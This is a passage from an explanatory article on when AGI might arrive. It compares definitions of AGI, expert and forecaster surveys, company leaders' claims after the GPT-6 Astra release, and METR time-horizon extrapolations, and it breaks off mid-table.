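# When AGI might arrive, and whether competition between AI developers brings it sooner

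## What is AGI, and what does a forecast of its arrival claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that can beat any human at chess but do nothing else. The idea is older than the present industry. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, cites a 1997 definition from international security, by which an AGI could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

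Several companies now say they intend to build such a system. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the best current capability, matter most for when AGI arrives. In the United States these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to the list in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Some Chinese companies compete with them.

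AI developers compete for chips, researchers, customers and capital. Winning one helps a developer win the others, because customers bring revenue, revenue attracts investors, and investors' money pays for chips and salaries. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors used to train AI) at a site in Texas, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their own leading models the week GPT-6 Astra launched.

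Each input's contribution to AI progress is uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers to imagine the past decade with half as much researcher effort, half the funding, half the work on training data, half the progress in algorithms or half the fall in computing costs. Respondents thought the smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress most, and the cuts to researcher effort and algorithmic progress least, though they expected a substantial reduction in every case. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misread the question.

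### What would count as AGI

A date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI, and five milestones recur. Grace and colleagues use two of them, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, in a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The third is the definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and successful forecasters that it polls every month (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The fourth, used by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, is the point at which AI takes over programming inside the AI companies. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a scenario that depends on this milestone. The fifth is the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

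| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work included? | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| AGI on the LEAP panel | A system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the cost of the human labour |
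| Automated Coder | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | No | None stated |
| AGI in the OpenAI charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Unclear | None stated |

HLMI and full automation of labour should be nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Yet in the newest round, researchers put HLMI at 2042 and full automation of labour at 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so the wording of the question can move an AGI date by half a century. Grace and colleagues had found a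 similar gap in earlier rounds and could not explain it. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or they may be predicting adoption despite the instructions.

Sources also define the same label differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the survey by Grace and colleagues but defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far lower bar than the survey's own definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

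The charter wording has a different weakness, which is that it does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. According to The Decoder, which cites reporting by The Information, OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft added a requirement that is easier to measure, that the systems generate around $100 billion or more in returns for early investors. Such a requirement measures commercial success at least as much as the systems' capabilities.

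Automated AI research has its own milestone because AI systems that do the work of improving AI could accelerate progress, and the broader milestones might then follow quickly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly expected AI agents to progress from assistants to "autonomous AI developers". They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers in companies. Automating programming would not by itself amount to AGI, because a company could reach the Automated Coder milestone with a system that cannot run a sales team.

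In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours argues that one much-quoted definition of AGI is both too strict and too loose. The definition comes from a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and has four conditions. One is general robotic ability, so a model that could do every remote office job might still fail. But the conditions don't cover long projects or new scientific insight, so another model might pass even if it couldn't do most remote jobs.

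### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI is here

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good test case for these definitions because it is very strong at some of what they cover and plainly weak at the rest.

The best case for calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI is its ability to learn. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in the other,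 which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. In that second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If AGI meant learning new games in as few moves as a person, Astra would qualify.

Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, reported Astra's success rates on three tests of office work relevant to OpenAI's charter: 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. The figures include no comparison with human professionals, so they do not settle whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. They are hard to reconcile with Astra meeting the LEAP definition, though, which requires a system to beat a top-tenth professional on nine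 tasks in ten in every office occupation. Astra is even further from HLMI, because the tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues include physically installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which Astra cannot do as software without a body.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". However, Fried reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as Hindustan Times noted in *GPT-6 Astra*.

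Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, hedged less, writing on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In the same post, he mentioned the Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 more about to come online (The Tribune, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*). He sells those processors. He had also announced AGI before, and had recently dismissed the term as more or less meaningless (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

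Marcus has the stronger argument. Huang and Brockman may well believe their claim, but neither tied it to a test that someone else could run. The claim is false under the HLMI definition and very probably false under the LEAP definition. It is arguable under OpenAI's charter, largely because "most" is so vague.

ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking number, calls Astra a step change in capability but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it introduced ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the test's environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the real world mostly does not.

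### How to read a forecast

Behind a date such as 2036 there is, or should be, a spread of probability over many years. Take an invented forecaster who has settled on a definition and divides her probability like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI first arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2031–2033 | 15% | 40% |
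| 2034–2036 | 10% | 50% |
| 2037–2060 | 25% | 75% |
| 2061–2100 | 5% | 80% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | |

Her median date, the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is 2036. Her quartiles, the years by which she gives it a 25% and a 75% chance, are 2030 and 2060. The gap between the quartiles measures her uncertainty, which is large at thirty years.

Suppose she gives no other single year more than a 7% chance. A newspaper could then truthfully report that she thinks 2030 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, even though she also thinks there is a 75% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. Her most likely year falls before her median because so much of her probability lies in a long tail of later years, which is common in forecasts of this kind.

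"AGI by 2030" can therefore mean quite different things. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may say it as a warning, because they think a one-in-ten chance of something this large deserves preparation. Another person may mean a 50% chance, and a third may mean that 2030 is the most likely year. Readers who see only the headline can't tell which is meant. OpenAI's charter is more careful. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which means a median date less than two years away.

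Many forecasts are also conditional. If the invented forecaster reports her forecast on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100, she leaves out the 20% she assigned to later or never and divides her other probabilities by 0.8. Her 40% chance of AGI by 2033 becomes 50%, so her median moves from 2036 to 2033 even though her beliefs haven't changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast is also conditional. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Headlines tend to report 2050 without the condition. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 to about 40% (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the median and the upper quartile, which suggests the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because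 they combine medians of separate answers.

Survey dates also depend on how individual forecasts are combined. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through them (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and has a long right-hand tail) and then averaged the curves. The group's "50% by" year is where this average curve crosses 50%, so it can differ from the typical respondent's answer. It also depends on how the question is asked. The combined answer was 17 years away for respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

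*My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It estimates adoption separately, with an even chance that AI will actually do half of these jobs within ten years of reaching that ability. A person could accept both estimates and still expect people to be working in most offices in 2036.

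Few prominent people in AI are this explicit. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change over time, found that most of the best-known people in the field make no specific prediction and seldom update the ones they do make. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction in a year's time. Without an agreed definition, Huang could call it correct at the end of 2027 and Marcus could call it wrong.

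## When do researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect AGI?

Estimates of when AGI will arrive come from AI researchers who answer surveys, from forecasters with good records on other subjects, from users of public forecasting sites and from the people who run AI companies. The year by which these groups give AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranges from 2033 to 2098, and some people say that AGI already exists.

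### AI researchers

The longest series of answers comes from AI Impacts, which has asked published AI researchers nearly identical questions four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). The table shows when the pooled answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI, which concerns every task, and of full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation.

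| Asked in | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) first gave 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Grace and colleagues later gave 2060.

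The date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024.

Researchers' expectations for particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though eleven moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks in less than ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, their long-term expectations seem to have changed more in 2023 than their near-term ones.

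AI Impacts calculated the years in the table from researchers' answers, so they depend on its choices in fitting and averaging those answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much those choices matter.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves that AI Impacts uses with curves that pass through all three of each respondent's points, and the pooled result hardly changed. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave a probability of 99.98%.

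Averaging people's answers matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 28% and the median is 5%. If the same people put the chance by 2100 at 20%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the mean is about 81% and the median is 95%. The mean therefore makes both early and very late arrival look more likely than the median does, because a few confident people pull it up for early dates and a few doubters pull it down for later ones. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted. With AI Impacts' method, the 2023 answers don't reach an 80% chance of full automation until 2843. He prefers the median, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

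He is much more confident that AI Impacts should show how much researchers disagree. When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, a quarter of experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On full automation by 2100, one large group of respondents puts the chance near zero and another puts it near 100%, so a single pooled year in between represents almost nobody's opinion.

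### Why "every job" comes 56 years after "every task"

The gap between HLMI and full automation also appears in the raw answers, so pooling did not create it. In 2023, among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for full automation.

One difference that Grace and colleagues point to is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". That assumption should bring the HLMI date forward somewhat, but it can't plausibly account for most of the gap. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. For the assumption alone to explain this difference, researchers would have to expect at least an 80% chance of a major disruption blocking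 progress.

The other difference is the order of the questions. Respondents first estimated when four specific occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and then gave a date for full automation. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured tasks in general.

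This can't be the whole explanation either, because the answers conflict even for a single job. As 80,000 Hours notes, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Adamczewski's tables show a median chance of 30% that machines would be able to do *every* task within the same 20 years. Both can't be right, since an AI researcher's job consists of tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent only some of the questions, so people who gave one of these answers may not have seen the other question.

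The most likely explanation is that people take "task" to mean something short and self-contained, and "occupation" to include more, such as being responsible for something for months or handling unexpected problems. If so, many respondents had an easier milestone in mind than the HLMI definition describes, and 2042 is too early for machines that can do everything people do at work. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the opposite error is also possible, because respondents may be failing to imagine their own profession without people in it.

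When AI Impacts first published the 2059 date, it said its forecast "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation. Adamczewski found that HLMI dates have had far more coverage than full-automation dates, and he argues for a single estimate that combines the two. For the 2023 answers, his combined estimate gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the published HLMI date of 2047.

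80,000 Hours argues instead that the "all tasks" question is more relevant for anyone who wants to know when AI might accelerate science or its own development. That is reasonable, provided the respondents really were thinking of all tasks.

### Who answers the survey

For the newest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. After removing those it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

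Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 response rate was 15%, and she cites an analysis of 199 other surveys that would predict about 10% for a survey sent to this many people. A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. She compared the two groups in 2023 and found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to reply. They also expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the date slightly earlier. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply, but they were only around a tenth of the researchers invited.

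Staff at frontier developers are a more serious omission. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents them, because it finds participants through conferences where their companies publish less and less. These staff know the most about unreleased models, and may well expect AGI sooner than academics do.

A rough calculation suggests that the absence of these staff had only a small effect on the survey's median date. It assumes that they should have made up a tenth of the sample and that all of them were certain HLMI would arrive before that date. On the 2023 curve, the chance of HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or a little under two percentage points a year. Adding the missing staff would therefore make the median about three years earlier, which is small compared with the 56-year gap.

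The age of the answers may matter more, because researchers gave them in December 2024 and AI companies now work quite differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

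The news outlet Cybernews ran a much smaller but more recent online poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031.

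This poll is weak evidence of what the field thinks. The sample is tiny, and doing "a wide range" of tasks is a far lower bar than doing every task. Some respondents also seem to have used the terms loosely, since 5.9% said that *superintelligence* (AI considerably better than the best human experts in many fields) already exists.

Just over half of the survey's respondents (52.4%) said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must have said this and also that AGI requires a breakthrough. Some of these people presumably expect the breakthrough soon, so a researcher can be sceptical about current methods and still expect AGI early.

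### Forecasting panels and sites

Few AI researchers have practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel therefore combines AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records at predicting other events. The institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

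The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and quartile dates for its arrival if it comes by then. Together, these imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts a 50% chance in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median date under the same assumption was slightly earlier, 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year.

An invented example shows how rough this arithmetic is. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 20%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 72% and 20%, and the median of those is 20%. The institute's panel is much larger and its answers probably produce a smaller error, but the estimate of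 the late 2050s could easily be off by several years.

The panellists were predicting a future vote, which could differ from the arrival of AGI itself. People who had seen the same test results for Astra disagreed completely about what to call it. Panellists might take years to recognise a system that meets the definition, or a majority might, in the excitement, accept one that doesn't.

A similar design caused a problem in the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the average answers as probabilities. But a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will. The blogger titotal published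 an account of the error, and the institute corrected its wording. Its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was fast. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots load dishwashers. Panellists who expected less progress still had to choose this scenario, and it may have made rapid progress seem normal to others. One of the researchers behind the survey replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes and that the panellists could understand this. That is a fair defence of the answers, but the descriptions could still have influenced what people expected. Neither objection applies directly to the 2026 AGI dates, because that question asked for a probability and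 a year rather than a choice between scenarios.

The panel expects substantial progress in the next few years, despite its late AGI date. Its median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, with an 80% success rate, by 2030. The superforecasters expect this by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts therefore expect nearly three decades to pass between that milestone and AI that beats top professionals at every office job. Many people with short timelines expect AI to be doing much of the research by then, which they think will make this last stretch quick.

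Metaculus users expect AGI much earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, as of February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, on a question with nearly 2,000 responses. In 2020 their median forecast was that AGI was 50 years away. By early 2025 the median had fallen to about 2031, but over the next twelve months it moved two years later.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that this question attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The question also uses the four-part definition of AGI, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict in some ways and too loose in others.

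Two groups of superforecasters have used the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in a survey known as XPT gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Some of the difference is due to timing, because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own estimate had become considerably earlier since 2022. Samotsvety's forecasters had also studied AI much more closely than the XPT group. One of the team's leaders, Eli Lifland, has since worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will take over programming.

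### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. When 80,000 Hours reviewed their statements in January 2025, they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. It estimated that they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026, and noted that their definition of AGI was unclear. Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived and Benaich's "AGI 2027" also lack a clear definition.

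A forecast about something else can also imply a date for AGI. In September 2026 the head of a safety research team at Anthropic said publicly that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. An AI capable of that would almost certainly be at or near AGI, so he must also see at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036. His statement does not indicate his median date for AGI.

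There are two reasons to discount what company leaders say. They need to raise money, and investors pay more for a company that is close to AGI than for one that is 30 years away. Selection would also bias their forecasts even if they were sincere, because someone who thought AGI was 50 years off would be unlikely to run a company that promises to build it.

However, leaders also see models before anyone else and know how much their companies plan to spend on the next ones. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI will probably arrive later than the leaders say, but "maybe only by a few years". Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading companies do. Both the experts and the leaders have relevant knowledge, so ignorance alone can't explain the gap between them.

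### Why the dates differ

The table sets the groups side by side, roughly from the earliest dates to the latest.

| Group | Asked | What has to happen | 25% by | 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders (80,000 Hours) | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | Not given |
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2029 | 2033 |
| Samotsvety (80,000 Hours) | 2023 | Same as Metaculus | About 2029 | Not given |
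| AI researchers, tasks (Portfolio) | December 2024 | HLMI | Not given | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Beats top-tenth professionals in every office occupation | Not given | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP superforecasters | 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100; otherwise late 2050s |
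| XPT superforecasters (80,000 Hours) | 2022 | Same as Metaculus | 2048 | Not given |
| AI researchers, occupations (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | Not given | 2098 |

Definitions have the largest measured effect on forecasts. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same pool in the same month, changing "task" to "occupation" in the question moved the forecast date by 56 years. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years also doubled the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

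The choice of forecasters has a less consistent effect. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question within the same few weeks, and their conditional medians are only three years apart. XPT and Samotsvety used the same definition about a year apart, but the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving differ by almost two decades. The two groups differed mostly in how closely they had followed AI, and ChatGPT was released between their forecasts. Superforecasters who have thought hard about AI tend to give earlier dates, either because of what they have learned or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to study it. Nobody has found a good way to separate these two explanations.

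Commercial incentives probably explain less of company leaders' early dates for AGI than the industry's critics suppose. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours estimated that company leaders saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. Metaculus users, most of whom had no company to promote, gave the same chance by 2027, and a one-year difference leaves little for commercial incentives to explain. The comparison is weaker because the two groups aren't independent. People who forecast AI on Metaculus read what company leaders say, so an exaggeration that begins as marketing could affect the Metaculus median.

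Researchers still disagree widely when they are asked the same form of question about the same definition. In 2023, among those who named a year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073. Part of that spread is surely noise. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and many of the others may have been naming a date for the first time.

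But part of the disagreement is a real dispute about whether today's methods can reach AGI, which also divided the researchers in the Cybernews poll. Forecasters who think current methods are enough can estimate a date from how fast AI is improving. Those who think a breakthrough is missing have to guess when somebody will make it, and past progress doesn't help much with that.

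## How are arrival dates calculated from trends?

Forecasters pick something they can measure, estimate the level it would have to reach for AGI, and extend the recent trend to find when it gets there. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about what that level is and whether the trend will continue.

### Early models: when could someone afford it?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to guess how much compute, or how many calculations, the training would take. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, then learning over the first 32 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds, takes about 10^24 calculations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the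 nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 calculations.

She spread her probability over these "biological anchors" and several in between. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would become more efficient and spending would grow. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that someone can afford the necessary compute by then. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

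The anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Developers have since used well over 10^24 calculations without reaching AGI, so the lowest anchor was too low, at least for their methods.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI does part of the work of AI research well before it can do all of it. This speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms, which shortens the final period before AGI. But Davidson still needed an estimate of how much compute AGI requires, which nobody knows how to measure. More recent models therefore start from what AI systems can already do.

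### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks range from small operations on a computer to software engineering and machine-learning research, and METR ran each model about eight times. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written like this:

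chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 0.6, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 1 hour 10 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

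The hours measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. An AI with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
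| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 version of the series, and the last two are later measurements. The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In the January version, it is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The result also depends on the tasks used to test the models. When METR introduced a new set in January, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This added at least one doubling between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though the models hadn't changed. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the margin of error of the old one.

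A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

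This makes any trend that starts with GPT-4 less reliable, since part of the growth came from that easy stretch. The recent trend is less affected, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had already passed 30 minutes. From that model to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months.

### Why METR can't measure the newest models well

METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set behind this series. In February 2026, it noted that most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, it is hard to tell from the results at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve METR chose. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20% but changed earlier models' values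 less.

METR responded by finding harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. The new set contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

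An AI's time horizon can depend more on the kind of task than on the model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% reliability horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of hours or days on the same tasks.

### From a time horizon to a date

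In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. If the milestone is a task that takes one person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000 / 3.1, or about 645. That is 9.3 doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Time for 9.3 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2 years 3 months | August 2028 |
| 4 months | 3 years 1 month | Mid-2029 |
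| 7 months | 5 years 5 months | Late 2031 |

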